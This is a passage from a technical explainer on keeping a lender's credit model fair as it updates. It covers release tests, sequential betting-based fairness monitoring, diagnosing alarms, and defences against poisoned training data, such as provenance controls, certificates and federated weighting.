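The range-based test was no better than never updating. The disagreement-based test approved no unacceptable updates, but it still missed most opportunities. Rehearsing old tasks during training worked better than any of the tests, so a good training method may matter more than a strict release test.

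The evidence comes from very simple simulated robots. Each task took a single push, and one candidate in each round was designed to leave old skills untouched, which favours a test that counts disagreements. Rehearsal also won't always work this well. The deepfake detectors kept their accuracy but lost fairness.

The statistical point does apply to lending. If a candidate update changes none of 1,000 decisions for group B, the lender can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 0.3% of all decisions for that group. The lender can therefore quickly approve updates that rarely affect the group and reserve larger tests for updates that affect it more often.

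Holding an update can also hurt applicants. If a candidate would raise group B's approval rate by 2 percentage points, each month's delay means 20 fewer loans for the group. The lender can estimate how often it holds or rejects acceptable candidates by retesting them later on more data. If many turn out to have been acceptable, its tests are too small or its margins too tight.

### How often to update

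How often the system changes determines how much time there is to test each release, how soon poisoned data can do harm, and how long mistakes last. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes how medical regulators also have to decide how much change to allow. Approving a system that keeps learning may expose patients to risks that develop later, while preventing it from changing limits the benefits.

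| | Continuous updates | Batched updates | Locked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to test | None before each change | Before each release | Before the first release |
| When poisoned records take effect | Immediately | At the next release, if the version passes | Not until someone retrains the model |
| When new data can correct an error | Almost immediately | At the next release | Not until someone retrains the model |

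Continuous updates suit systems such as fraud detectors, where conditions change within hours and operators learn the true outcome quickly. The lender gains little from them because its loans take months to fall due. Updating continuously would also leave it more exposed to poisoning.

A locked model can still become less fair as the applicants change, and locking it does not stop the lender's assistant from saving notes or retrieving new documents.

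Batched updates are therefore the best fit for the lender, which still has to choose between, say, monthly and quarterly releases. Quarterly releases need four tests a year instead of twelve, so each test can have an error rate of 1.25% instead of 0.42% within the same 5% budget. Each test can also use about 3,000 group B applicants instead of 1,000. But a faulty version stays in use longer. If it wrongly refuses 20 people in group B each month, it refuses 60 before the next quarterly release.

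The lender can combine these approaches by letting a copy of the model learn continuously without using it for decisions. Each quarter, the lender submits a frozen version of the copy to the release test. It can also allow an emergency release between quarters, provided the new version passes the same test and counts against the same error budget. For medical software, Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. They suggest the reviews because no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements.

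## Monitoring fairness in live use

A version that passes its release test can still become less fair in use. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), organisations typically audit systems for lending and similar decisions once, at launch, and rarely monitor them afterwards. The lender can recalculate its approval gap every month with little effort, but random variation limits what one month of data can show.

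### What a monthly check can detect

For approval rates p(A) and p(B) among n(A) and n(B) applicants, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(A) × (1 − p(A)) / n(A) + p(B) × (1 − p(B)) / n(B)).

With the lender's usual figures, this is 1.96 × √(0.000027 + 0.000245), or 3.2 percentage points.

If the true gap rose from 3 points to 6, the measured gap would still be below the tolerance of 5 in more than a quarter of months. Even if it came out at exactly 6, the interval would run from 2.7 to 9.3, which includes both the old gap and the tolerance. Comparing the new month with the previous one would not reliably detect the rise either, because the change between two monthly gaps has a margin of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise.

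The next table shows how the margin grows as the smaller group shrinks, assuming its approval rate stays at 57% and group A still has 9,000 applicants.

| Applicants in the smaller group | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 21.7 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many applicants. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) describes the same problem for gaps in accuracy and concludes that standard estimates are unreliable unless the operator has an unrealistically large set of records with known outcomes.

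The lender could pool a year of data, which would cut the margin to 0.9 points. But if the gap had been 3 points for eleven months and then jumped to 9, the pooled gap would be only 3.5 points. Monitoring tools such as the one presented in *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) let the operator calculate rates over the full history or a sliding window. A short window shows changes sooner but gives noisier results.

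### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

The lender might instead retest all its data each time more arrives and raise an alarm at the first significant result. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the lender runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. The measured gap fluctuates as data accumulate, so each extra test is another chance for a random fluctuation to trigger an alarm. If the two groups had equal approval rates, a lender that tested weekly would have about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, and a false alarm would be certain if it kept testing forever.

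Making each test stricter than the last would control false alarms, as it does for repeated release tests, but it would also make real gaps increasingly hard to detect.

### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use a test that an operator can consult after every decision. Imagine a sceptic who starts with a pot of 1 and bets that the system favours one group. In each round, the sceptic sets a bet, then sees one decision from each group:

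new pot = old pot × (1 + bet × (a − b)).

Here a is 1 if the system approves the person from group A and 0 if it refuses, and b is the same for group B. A positive bet wins when the system approves only the person from group A. With a bet of 0.2, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Group A | Group B | Pot is multiplied by | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.20 |
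| 2 | Approved | Approved | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | Refused | Approved | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Approved | Refused | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The alarm sounds when the pot reaches 20. If the approval rates are equal, wins and losses balance and the average pot stays at 1, whatever the bets. At most one sceptic in 20 can then ever reach a pot of 20, because if more did, and stopped betting there, the average would exceed 1. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% however often the lender checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

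The sceptic may change the bet between rounds, using only earlier results. Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a bet of 0 and adjusts it between −0.5 and 0.5, so it also learns which group the system favours. If one group supplies more applicants, as at the lender, the sceptic waits until there is a decision from each group, then averages any that have accumulated within each group.

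They prove that the expected number of rounds before a justified alarm is at most of the order of

(1 / gap²) × log(1 / (gap² × 0.05)),

so halving the gap makes detection take somewhat more than four times as long. The constants in the proof are very cautious. For a gap of 10 points, they allow about 103,000 rounds, whereas a sceptic who happened to choose the best fixed bet would need only about 300.

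In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, the betting test kept to its false alarm rate and almost always detected unfairness sooner than the alternatives with the same rate. Repeating an ordinary test without correction was occasionally faster, but its false alarm rate was around 50%.

### Allowing for a tolerance

The lender accepts gaps of up to 5 points, so it needs an alarm that sounds only for larger ones. Chugg and colleagues run two games side by side. One multiplies its pot by 1 + bet × (a − b − 0.05), and the other by 1 + bet × (b − a − 0.05). The alarm sounds when either pot reaches 40, which keeps the combined false alarm rate at 5%. Their stated range for the bets includes negative values, but an operator has to exclude these because a negative bet would grow the pot whenever the gap was safely inside the tolerance, and the alarm would eventually sound for a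 system that met the standard.

Detection time now depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. The table gives rough detection times for the lender, assuming nine decisions from group A for each one from group B and the best fixed bet for each gap. In practice, detection takes longer because the lender has to learn a good bet as it goes.

| True gap (points) | Group B applicants needed | Time |
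|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20,000 | 20 months |
| 8 | 2,300 | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 820 | 25 days |
| 15 | 210 | 6 days |

So the lender would soon catch a serious failure, but a gap just over the limit could last for more than a year.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found a similar pattern with a different sequential test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. They audited models that predict income from US census data, also with a tolerance of 5 points, and allowed up to 4,000 queries. When the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 17 points, the audit took about 200 queries on average. At about 9 points, it took about 2,400, and at least a quarter of the audits were inconclusive. Equal opportunity was harder to test, with 70–80% of audits inconclusive at gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points. Their stopping rule also lacks the exact guarantee of the betting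 test.

A long quiet period can also slow detection. Suppose the lender's gap stays at 3 points for a month while the sceptic keeps betting 0.1 that it exceeds 5. The pot falls to about 0.035, and must then grow more than a thousandfold before the alarm sounds. Adaptive bets reduce this problem because they shrink when they keep losing. The lender could also divide the starting money among games that begin on different dates, so that some is still intact when the gap widens. Restarting the test with each release is another option, but four tests a year at 5% each would allow a yearly false alarm rate of up to 20%.

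### Monitors that follow a changing population

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes monitors that estimate the current size of a gap, whereas the betting test shows whether one exists. One example is the difference in average credit score between two groups as a bank lends to them. The monitor uses only the sequence of applicants, decisions and repayments, so it needs no access to the bank's model.

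Observations go out of date when scores keep changing, so the monitor adjusts for the changes. Suppose group B's average has risen by 2 points since monitoring began. A score of 652 recorded today then counts as 650 when the monitor estimates the starting average. The monitor averages all the adjusted scores and adds the 2 points back to estimate today's average. It does the same for group A and reports an interval for the difference between the two averages. In simulations, each new estimate took about 3 microseconds. The estimates also showed that a simulated bank maximising its reward ended up with a smaller difference between the groups than one following equal opportunity.

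To make these adjustments, the operator must know how much each event changes the average. In the example, a repaid loan adds one point to the borrower's score and a default removes one, but real scores follow more complicated rules. Henzinger and colleagues also assume that repayment becomes known immediately. Their 95% confidence applies to each moment separately, so a lender that raised an alarm whenever an interval crossed a limit would again get too many false alarms. The method suits a lender that wants to track its effect on borrowers' finances, but the betting test is better for deciding whether the approval gap exceeds 5 points.

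### Testing many groups at once

A lender usually has more than two groups to protect. It can run one betting game for each group, but then has to combine the results. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways to combine them. The table applies these to ten games, with the alarm threshold set at 20.

| Method | One pot at 250, nine at 0.5 | All ten pots at 1.5 |
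|---|---|---|
| Largest pot divided by ten (Bonferroni) | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the pots | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| Product of the pots | 0.5 | 57.7 |
| Half the average plus half the product | 13.0 | 29.6 |

The average works well when the system treats one group badly, and the product works well when it treats many groups slightly badly. The balanced method in the last row always performs nearly as well as the better of the two. In a simulation with 250 groups, the product and the balanced method raised the alarm within about 50 steps when three-quarters of the groups had a problem. When only a few groups had a problem, the product had still not raised the alarm after 1,000 steps.

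The product is valid only if the games are independent. If the lender compares every group with the same group A applicants, a run of unusual decisions in group A affects all the games, and multiplying the pots counts that evidence several times. The average is still valid in this case. With any of the methods, an alarm shows only that at least one group has a problem, so the lender still has to find out which.

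### Audits that choose their next case

Checking the lender's assistant takes more work per case, because someone has to grade each answer. An auditor can save effort by checking more cases in the areas where the first errors appear. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when cases are selected this way, but a betting test is, because the auditor chooses each case before seeing its result.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test, which checks whether every subgroup above a minimum size meets a standard, such as 83% correct answers. To detect subgroups with only about 63% correct answers, for example, the auditor multiplies the pot by 0.37 / 0.17 = 2.18 after a wrong answer and by 0.63 / 0.83 = 0.76 after a correct one. If the system is right only 58% of the time on the cases the auditor picks, the pot reaches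 20 after about 18 answers on average.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor was not given the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations, an auditor with advance knowledge of where the system failed needed only 15–25 cases.

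Passing such an audit means little if the auditor is bad at finding failures. In the simulations, flawed systems often passed audits that followed a fixed sampling plan. The lender should therefore record both the result and how the auditor searched. Finding a failing subgroup shows only that the assistant serves some people badly. To show a fairness gap, the auditor would have to compare that subgroup with others.

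### Outcomes that arrive late

The lender knows its approval gap at once, but it has to wait for repayments before it can check calibration or error rates. If loans run for a year and the lender releases a new version every quarter, the full results for one version arrive after four more releases. Baumeister and colleagues show how to program a monitor for such delays. Their example monitor matches each prediction of reoffending with what happened over the next two years. The lender should store the version number with every decision so it can trace each outcome to the right version.

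Some fairness measures need no data on outcomes. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, compare the groups' scores before any cutoff applies. Their method sorts each group by score, divides it into equal parts such as tenths, and takes the difference in average score between matching parts. In one of their illustrations, two groups have nearly equal rates of favourable decisions at one cutoff, but rates of 60% and 90% at another. The lender could use this method to find a difference in scores before a change of cutoff turns it into an approval gap. *FairCanary* criticises standard fairness measures for missing such differences, and two of its three authors did most of the work while employed at a monitoring company. A difference in scores does not prove unfairness, though, because the groups may repay at different rates.

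Monitoring the model's explanations is less reliable, because a stable list of its most important features does not guarantee stable fairness. *FMMO* (2026) describes an experiment in which fairness across age groups worsened, although age was not among the five most important features before or after the change.

A monitor can also measure the wrong stage of a process. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites research on ride-sharing platforms that changed what drivers could see about a request. Discrimination no longer appeared when drivers accepted requests, but appeared in later cancellations. The lender should likewise compare how many people in each group start an application, finish it, get an offer and receive the money.

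### Missing, inferred and overlapping groups

Some applicants leave the group field blank, and some lenders do not ask for this information. An operator may then use software to infer membership from names and addresses, which tends to make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the software labels 20% of group B as A and 5% of group A as B. Of the 1,250 people it labels B, 450 belong to group A. If the true gap is 6 points, the measured gap is 3.7, which is within the lender's tolerance.

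The lender can correct the measured gap if the labelling errors are unrelated to approval. Here, 64% of the people labelled B belong to group B, and so do 2.3% of those labelled A. Dividing the measured gap of 3.7 points by the difference between these shares, 0.617, gives a corrected gap of 6 points. The lender needs a sample of people with verified group membership to learn the error rates. The correction fails if the software mostly misses members of group B who live in wealthier areas, because these people probably have higher approval rates than the rest of their group.

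Intersections of groups quickly become too small to test. If 20 self-employed women in group B apply each month, the margin of error for their approval gap is about 22 points. A year of data reduces it to 6. Methods that search for failing subgroups usually set a minimum size, and Zhou and colleagues used 5% of all cases. At the lender, that is 500 people a month, so the search would ignore any subgroup that makes up less than half of group B.

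Smoothing makes a small group's approval rate look steadier by mixing it with an expected rate. If the lender approves 3 of 10 people and adds 40 hypothetical applicants approved at an expected rate of 57%, the smoothed rate is (3 + 22.8) / 50, or 52%. This prevents an alarm over ten decisions, but it would also hide real mistreatment of those ten people. For groups this small, the lender learns more by having someone review the individual refusals.

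### Finding the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows that a gap probably exceeds its limit, but the cause could be a change in the applicants, an update, a feedback loop, a technical fault or an attack. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, warns that staff can stop paying attention when alerts are poorly explained. The lender can narrow down the cause with a few checks.

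| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run a new test on later applicants | The gap does not reappear |
| Technical fault | Recalculate the model's inputs from the original applications | The values differ from those the model received |
| Changed applicants | Run an earlier version on new applications | Its gap has widened too |
| Changed system | Replay old applications through the current version | Its decisions differ from those on file |
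| Feedback loop | Compare predicted and actual repayment among randomly approved applicants | The model underrates one group |
| Poisoned training data | Retrain without one data source at a time | The gap shrinks when one source is missing |

Replaying old inputs works only if the lender has kept them exactly as the system received them, along with the thresholds then in force. For the assistant, the lender must also have kept the retrieved documents and saved notes. The assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so the lender should repeat each question and compare the rates. If an outside company supplies the underlying model, replay can also reveal unannounced changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes between a provider replacing the model and changing how it delivers the same model.

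The timing of a gap can also help identify its cause. A jump on the day of a release suggests that the update caused it, and a slow rise suggests a change in the population, although an attacker can also work slowly. When Baumeister and colleagues monitored content moderation on the Google Play Store in December 2025, the automated share of decisions on German content varied widely and approached 100% at weekends. A weekly pattern like this is more likely to come from staffing than from the model. The lender can also compare fairness measures. Asiaee and Aryan showed that equalized odds should still hold if only repayment rates have changed, so if it fails too, something else has changed.

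*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that automates part of this search. The method looks for subgroups in which accuracy has fallen, tests whether the inputs or the link between inputs and outcomes changed, and then looks for variables that could explain the change. The researchers tried it on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When the model moved from one hospital to another, its accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in one large subgroup. The method pointed to the number of emergency visits, and it turned out that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup.

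Retraining straight away would have left that fault in place. Such retraining can also harm people whom the original problem did not affect. In the same study, a model that predicts public health insurance coverage lost accuracy when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it on everyone raised its overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but its AUC in one subgroup was 0.42, worse than chance. An update aimed at the affected people and variables reached 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup, although the subgroup figures are very uncertain.

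Attacks are the hardest cause to establish. Suppose the lender's gap has risen to 8 points, and replay shows that the latest update caused most of the rise. The lender retrains the model several times, leaving out a different source each time. Without one broker's records the gap is 4.5 points, while leaving out any other source changes it by less than half a point. This identifies the source of the influence, but the broker may simply serve riskier customers. The lender has to contact a sample of the broker's borrowers to check that they exist and that their recorded outcomes are true. If the records are false, it still has to find out whether someone forged them or made a mistake. And if an attacker spread the records over many sources, or made them match genuine ones, this comparison may not reveal the attack.

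An attacker can also target the monitor, because false applications distort the measured gap in live use just as they do in test records. The lender should therefore calculate the gap both for all applicants and for verified applicants alone, and investigate if the two figures differ.

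## Keeping out poisoned data and repairing the model

Keeping a forged record out of the training data is usually easier than removing its influence from a trained model. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that analysing the records alone cannot expose every forgery, so the lender also needs to know where each record came from.

### Controls on incoming records

The lender should record who supplied each piece of training data, when it arrived, how staff verified it and which versions of the model trained on it. If a broker turns out to have forged applications, the lender can then find all of that broker's data and every model version trained on it. An insider who can edit the training data might also edit this history, so the lender should keep it in a log that staff can add to but not change.

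The lender should also limit how much of each group's data can come from any one source. Under an overall limit of 1% of the lender's records, a broker could still add 100 false refusals to group B, which cut the group's recorded approval rate to 51.8% in the earlier example. If the broker can add only 20 records to group B, the rate falls no further than 55.9%. The limit fails if one attacker can pose as several brokers, so it has to apply to verified identities. It also penalises an honest broker who mostly serves group B. The lender can keep all of that broker's records but weight them to count as 20 in total.

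The lender can check the rest of its data against a trusted sample. *FR-Train* (2020), a training method meant to be both fair and robust, uses a set of clean records equal to 10% of the training data. For the lender, that would be 1,000 applicants a month whose identity, group and outcome it has confirmed itself. Choosing 500 from each group, instead of sampling purely at random, reduces the margin of error for the approval gap from about 10 percentage points to 6. These records must stay out of training, and brokers should not influence which ones the lender picks.

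### Filters and their cost to small groups

One kind of filter tests how each new batch of records affects a trial model. The lender trains one version of the model on trusted records alone and another on the same records plus the batch, then compares the two on other trusted records. If adding the batch makes the model worse, the lender rejects it.

Whether the filter accepts a batch depends on how the lender measures "worse". Suppose group A makes up 90% of applicants and group B 10%, and a batch of genuine records raises accuracy by 5 points in group B but lowers it by 1 point in group A. Overall accuracy changes by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 points, so the filter rejects the batch. A poisoned batch with the opposite effects would raise overall accuracy by 0.4 points and pass. The lender therefore has to compare accuracy within each group.

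Outlier filters can have the same bias. Some that Koh and colleagues tested discard records far from their class average. Suppose borrowers who repaid had held their jobs for an average of 10 years in group A and 4 years in group B. If nine in ten of these borrowers are from group A, the class average is 9.4 years. A typical member of group A is 0.6 years from that average, while a typical member of group B is 5.4 years from it.

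*Picket* (2020) presents a filter for corrupted tables and compares the share of clean records it keeps in majority and minority groups. On two demographic datasets, the difference was under 5 percentage points for most attributes, while other filters favoured the majority on some attributes. Even a 5-point difference would matter to the lender. If its filter kept 98% of group A's genuine records and 93% of group B's, it would discard 70 of group B's 1,000 genuine records every month.

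*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a defence that removes training examples to protect privacy. On images of coloured digits, it removed minority examples more often, and the model's performance fell more for the minority. The paper argues that this is partly unavoidable, because models memorise unusual examples more strongly and the defence has to target memorised examples. A test example planted in a minority group scored 1.145 on the paper's measure of memorisation, against 0.043 for one planted in a majority group. A filter against poisoning targets different records, so its bias could be smaller or larger.

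Deleting records can also make a dataset look fairer than it is. Duong and Conrad (2024) point out in *Trusting Fair Data* that removing a whole group may improve measured fairness. They require deletions to keep every group represented and remove as few records as possible.

Using a separate filter for each group would avoid comparing group B's records with group A's average. But group B is small, so forged records could more easily shift the average its filter relies on. It is safer to set flagged records aside and contact a sample of the applicants. The lender can also run the filter on its verified records to count the genuine ones rejected in each group.

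### How a certificate bounds the trained model

Filters can miss poisoned records, so some researchers try to prove how much harm such records could do. A certificate proves that no poisoning within a stated limit can change a stated result. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes certificates by tracking every value that each parameter could reach during training.

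Ordinary training processes the records in batches and updates each parameter by

new value = old value − learning rate × average gradient,

where a record's gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, that record pushes the parameter. The method of Sosnin and colleagues stores a lowest and a highest possible value for each parameter. At every batch, it works out how far the attacker's worst choice of records could push the parameter each way, and widens the range accordingly.

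Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and the 100 records in the first batch have an average gradient of −0.2. Without poisoning, the parameter moves to 0.52. Now suppose an attacker can alter any five records, but each record's gradient is limited to between −1 and 1. Each altered record can change the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so the average changes by at most 0.1 and the parameter by at most 0.01, which puts it between 0.51 and 0.53. In the next batch, even genuine records can have a range of gradients, because these depend on where in that interval the parameter lies. The interval therefore keeps growing. If the first batch had 1,000 records and the attacker still altered only five, the interval after that batch would be a tenth as wide.

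After training, the operator calculates the range of scores an applicant could receive from any parameter values within the final limits. If the lowest score is above the cutoff, no attack within the budget could have caused a refusal. If the range includes the cutoff, the result is inconclusive. Applying this check to a test set gives the certified accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any model poisoned within the budget could have.

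The attacker's budget can take two forms. In one, the attacker may change up to n records per batch, altering features and labels by limited amounts. In the other, the attacker may add or remove up to n arbitrary records per batch, and the operator has to cap each record's gradient, as in the example. An operator who knows only the total number of suspect records must therefore also consider how many could fall in the same batch.

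In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues started with a model that sorted retinal scans into normal and abnormal, then trained its last layer further on scans that included a new disease. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing this disease. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certificate guaranteed at least the accuracy the model had before the extra training. If the attacker could instead change the images slightly, by up to 0.02 per pixel value, the guarantee held for up to about 500 altered scans.

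The computation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but the guarantees weaken for larger models and longer training. It assumes that the attacker achieves the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could do. In a comparison on handwritten digits, an older method, deep partition aggregation, did at least as well in every setting. It splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. If 2,000 of 3,000 models vote to approve an applicant, an attacker who adds fewer than 500 records cannot reverse the result, because each record affects only one model. This requires training and storing all 3,000 models.

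*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) obtains tighter ranges by taking into account that the same input affects several parts of a model. In a small example, an earlier method put an output between −4 and 2, while this one put it between −4 and 0. The method also handles categories such as employment status, which are common in loan applications. However, it must solve two optimisation problems for every parameter at every training step.

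### Whether certificates cover fairness

Neither of these papers certifies fairness. Lorenz and colleagues say that their method could in principle, but they test only whether predictions stay correct. The lender could derive a limit on the approval gap from certificates for individual applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified approvals | 58% | 53% |
| Certified refusals | 38% | 37% |
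| Not certified | 4% | 10% |
| Possible approval rate | 58–62% | 53–63% |

The gap among these applicants could reach 62 − 53 = 9 points, above the lender's tolerance of 5, even though at least 90% of decisions in each group are certified. The true worst case may be smaller, because a single attack may not be able to change all the uncertified decisions in this way.

Certificates can also protect one group better than another. In *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) measured how many people's predictions would provably stay the same if some training labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of people certified, with blank cells for tests that ran out of memory.

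| Labels that may be wrong | Drug use | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 94.5 | 81.9 | 95.8 |
| 0.1% | 94.5 | 71.5 | 72.9 |
| 0.2% | 94.5 | 47.8 | 70.2 |
| 0.4% | 92.1 | 20.6 | 34.8 |
| 0.7% | 85.1 | 3.0 | |
| 1% | 7.1 | 3.0 | |

With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels wrong, or about 18 labels, the method certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The decision tree separated outcomes less cleanly for Black people, so fewer wrong labels could reverse their predictions. Random changes to the data also reversed more predictions for Black people, which suggests that loose bounds alone don't explain the difference.

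The result also depended on which labels Meyer and colleagues assumed might be wrong. When they allowed errors only in White people's negative labels, the differences between groups almost disappeared. An operator therefore needs good reasons for its choice of which label errors to allow for, and how many, and should report certified rates for each group. A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the certificate shows only that the suspected errors would not change it.

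### Attackers who adapt to a live system

The certificates above assume that the operator trains on a fixed dataset. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a system that updates after every record, and an attacker who watches it and adapts. Each incoming record has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker. The certificate limits the average harm over a long run:

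average harm ≤ largest value of (harm now + expected V after the update − V now).

The operator chooses V, a function of the model's parameters. Over a long run, V's rises and falls cancel out, so only the harm remains in the average. Any choice of V gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives a limit too high to be useful.

Suppose a system estimates group B's repayment rate and moves the estimate slightly towards each new outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The true rate is 84%, the attacker controls 2% of records, and the harm is how far the estimate falls below 84%. If V is minus the estimate divided by the learning rate, the expression in brackets simplifies to 0.02 × (0.84 − z), where z is the outcome the attacker records. Its largest value is about 0.017, when z is 0. The estimate therefore can't be more than 1.7 points too low on average, however the attacker times the false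 defaults.

Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for poisoning rates of 1% to 5% on image-sorting tasks, and the attacks they tried always did less harm than the limits. They also used the certificate to choose safer settings for the learner, such as its learning rate. The operator can choose whose errors count as harm, so a lender could try to bound the errors for group B alone. The experiments, however, used errors on the general population.

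The method currently works only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. ServiceNow's article on the research, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, suggests using it for fraud detection and for models trained on human feedback. The paper tested it on ratings of chatbot answers, but with a linear model that scored the answers, not the chatbot itself.

### Protecting a group from tampering elsewhere

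Forged records from group A can change decisions about group B, because one model learns from both. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, ask for a model in which tampering outside a group has almost no effect on that group's average prediction. For every group the operator names, the model must satisfy

s × change in average prediction ≤ (r + c) / n + e,

where s is the group's share of the population, r is the number of the group's records that the attacker adds or removes, c is the change in its number of positive outcomes, n is the number of original records and e is a small error.

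If an attacker alters only group A's records, r and c are zero for group B, leaving only e. With e at 0.1% and s at 10%, group B's average prediction can move by at most 1 point. If the attacker instead adds 100 false refusals to group B, the limit rises to 11 points. The guarantee confines damage to the group the attacker tampers with, but doesn't repair it.

Hu and colleagues achieve this by correcting a trained model until its average prediction for each group matches the group's own records. If poisoned data from group A leads the model to predict that 80% of group B will repay, but group B's records show 84%, the correction raises the predictions for group B. Groups may overlap, so the lender could protect both group B and self-employed people.

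They tested the correction on US census data by changing the recorded incomes of White men. Ordinary models then made biased predictions for White women and for Black men and women, whose records had not changed. The corrected models kept this bias low without losing accuracy. However, a correct average score does not guarantee a correct approval rate, because small shifts in scores near the cutoff can change many decisions while barely changing the average.

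### Models that several lenders train together

Lenders can train a shared model without exchanging customer records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which combines them. One dishonest lender could send changes that make the model unfair but keep it accurate.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, give less weight to lenders whose models have larger fairness gaps:

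weight = (h − gap) / (sum of h − gap over all lenders),

where the gap is in equal opportunity, from 0 to 1, and h is a setting just above 1. With h at 1.01 and gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the weights are 41%, 41% and 18%. The server also caps the size of each lender's changes, since a lender could otherwise make up for a low weight by sending larger ones.

They tested the rule with three participants, one of which trained its model to widen the difference between groups. Equal weighting would give the attacker 33.3%. Each cell shows the attacker's weight under Fairis, then the percentage-point difference between the attacker's accuracy and an honest participant's.

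| Attack strength | German credit | Taiwan credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4%, 4.0 | 26.8%, 1.2 | 34.3%, 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.4%, 6.3 | 19.8%, 0.5 | 33.5%, 18.3 |
| 1 | 11.8%, 7.0 | 15.2%, 3.8 | 33.6%, 23.8 |
| 2 | 0.5%, 14.5 | 4.8%, 11.1 | 18.3%, 20.1 |

The rule worked best on the Taiwan data, where it cut the weight of attackers that an accuracy check would probably have missed. On Adult, the honest participants' models were already so unfair that attackers received more than an equal share of the weight in all but the strongest attack. Reducing the attacker's weight did not always make the honest participants' models fairer. On the Taiwan data, their fairness gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every rule tested.

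Fairis also relies on participants to report their gaps honestly. In the three-lender example, an attacker who reported a gap of zero instead of 0.6 would raise its weight from 18% to 36%. Even honest reports can mislead, because gaps measured separately may cancel out or hide a larger one. Trivedi and colleagues give a case in which every participant has a gap of zero but the combined population has a gap of 0.98.

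Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, have a different aim, which is to make the shared model similarly accurate for every participant. Their rule gives more weight to participants with a high loss, meaning those the model currently serves badly:

weight = 1 + k × loss / (loss + t).

Wrong labels also produce a high loss, so the formula keeps the weight below 1 + k. With k and t both at 1, a loss of 1 gives a weight of 1.5, and the weight stays below 2 however high the loss is.

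In tests on photographs of everyday objects, two of the ten participants had wrong labels, either random or swapped in fixed pairs. The table shows the honest participants' average accuracy and the lowest accuracy among them, in percent.

| Rule | Random labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 60.6, 37.6 | 60.0, 33.0 |
| q-FFL (more weight to high losses, no cap) | 60.6, 46.3 | 62.7, 38.4 |
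| q-FFL with extreme values removed | 32.7, 0.5 | 34.3, 8.7 |
| AdaFed (rescales each participant's changes) | 61.2, 46.0 | 61.7, 50.5 |
| FairMean | 61.5, 52.0 | 61.4, 51.0 |

Removing extreme values did the most damage, probably because participants with unusual data send unusual but useful changes. Outlier filters cause the same problem for small groups. FairMean did best for the worst-served participant, though AdaFed came close when labels were swapped. Zheng and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so FairMean would help group B only indirectly, for instance if one participant mostly served its members.

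### Rolling back, retraining and adjusting decisions

When the lender finds poisoned records after an alarm, it should stop all updates and set the suspect records aside. It then has to choose how to repair the model.

Rolling back means returning to a version of the model from before the poisoning. It is quick, but the lender has to know when the poisoning began, which is hard if the attacker added records gradually over ten months. The old version may also be unfair to today's applicants, just as the lender's original model was unfair after the local employer closed. The lender should therefore test it on recent verified applications before using it again.

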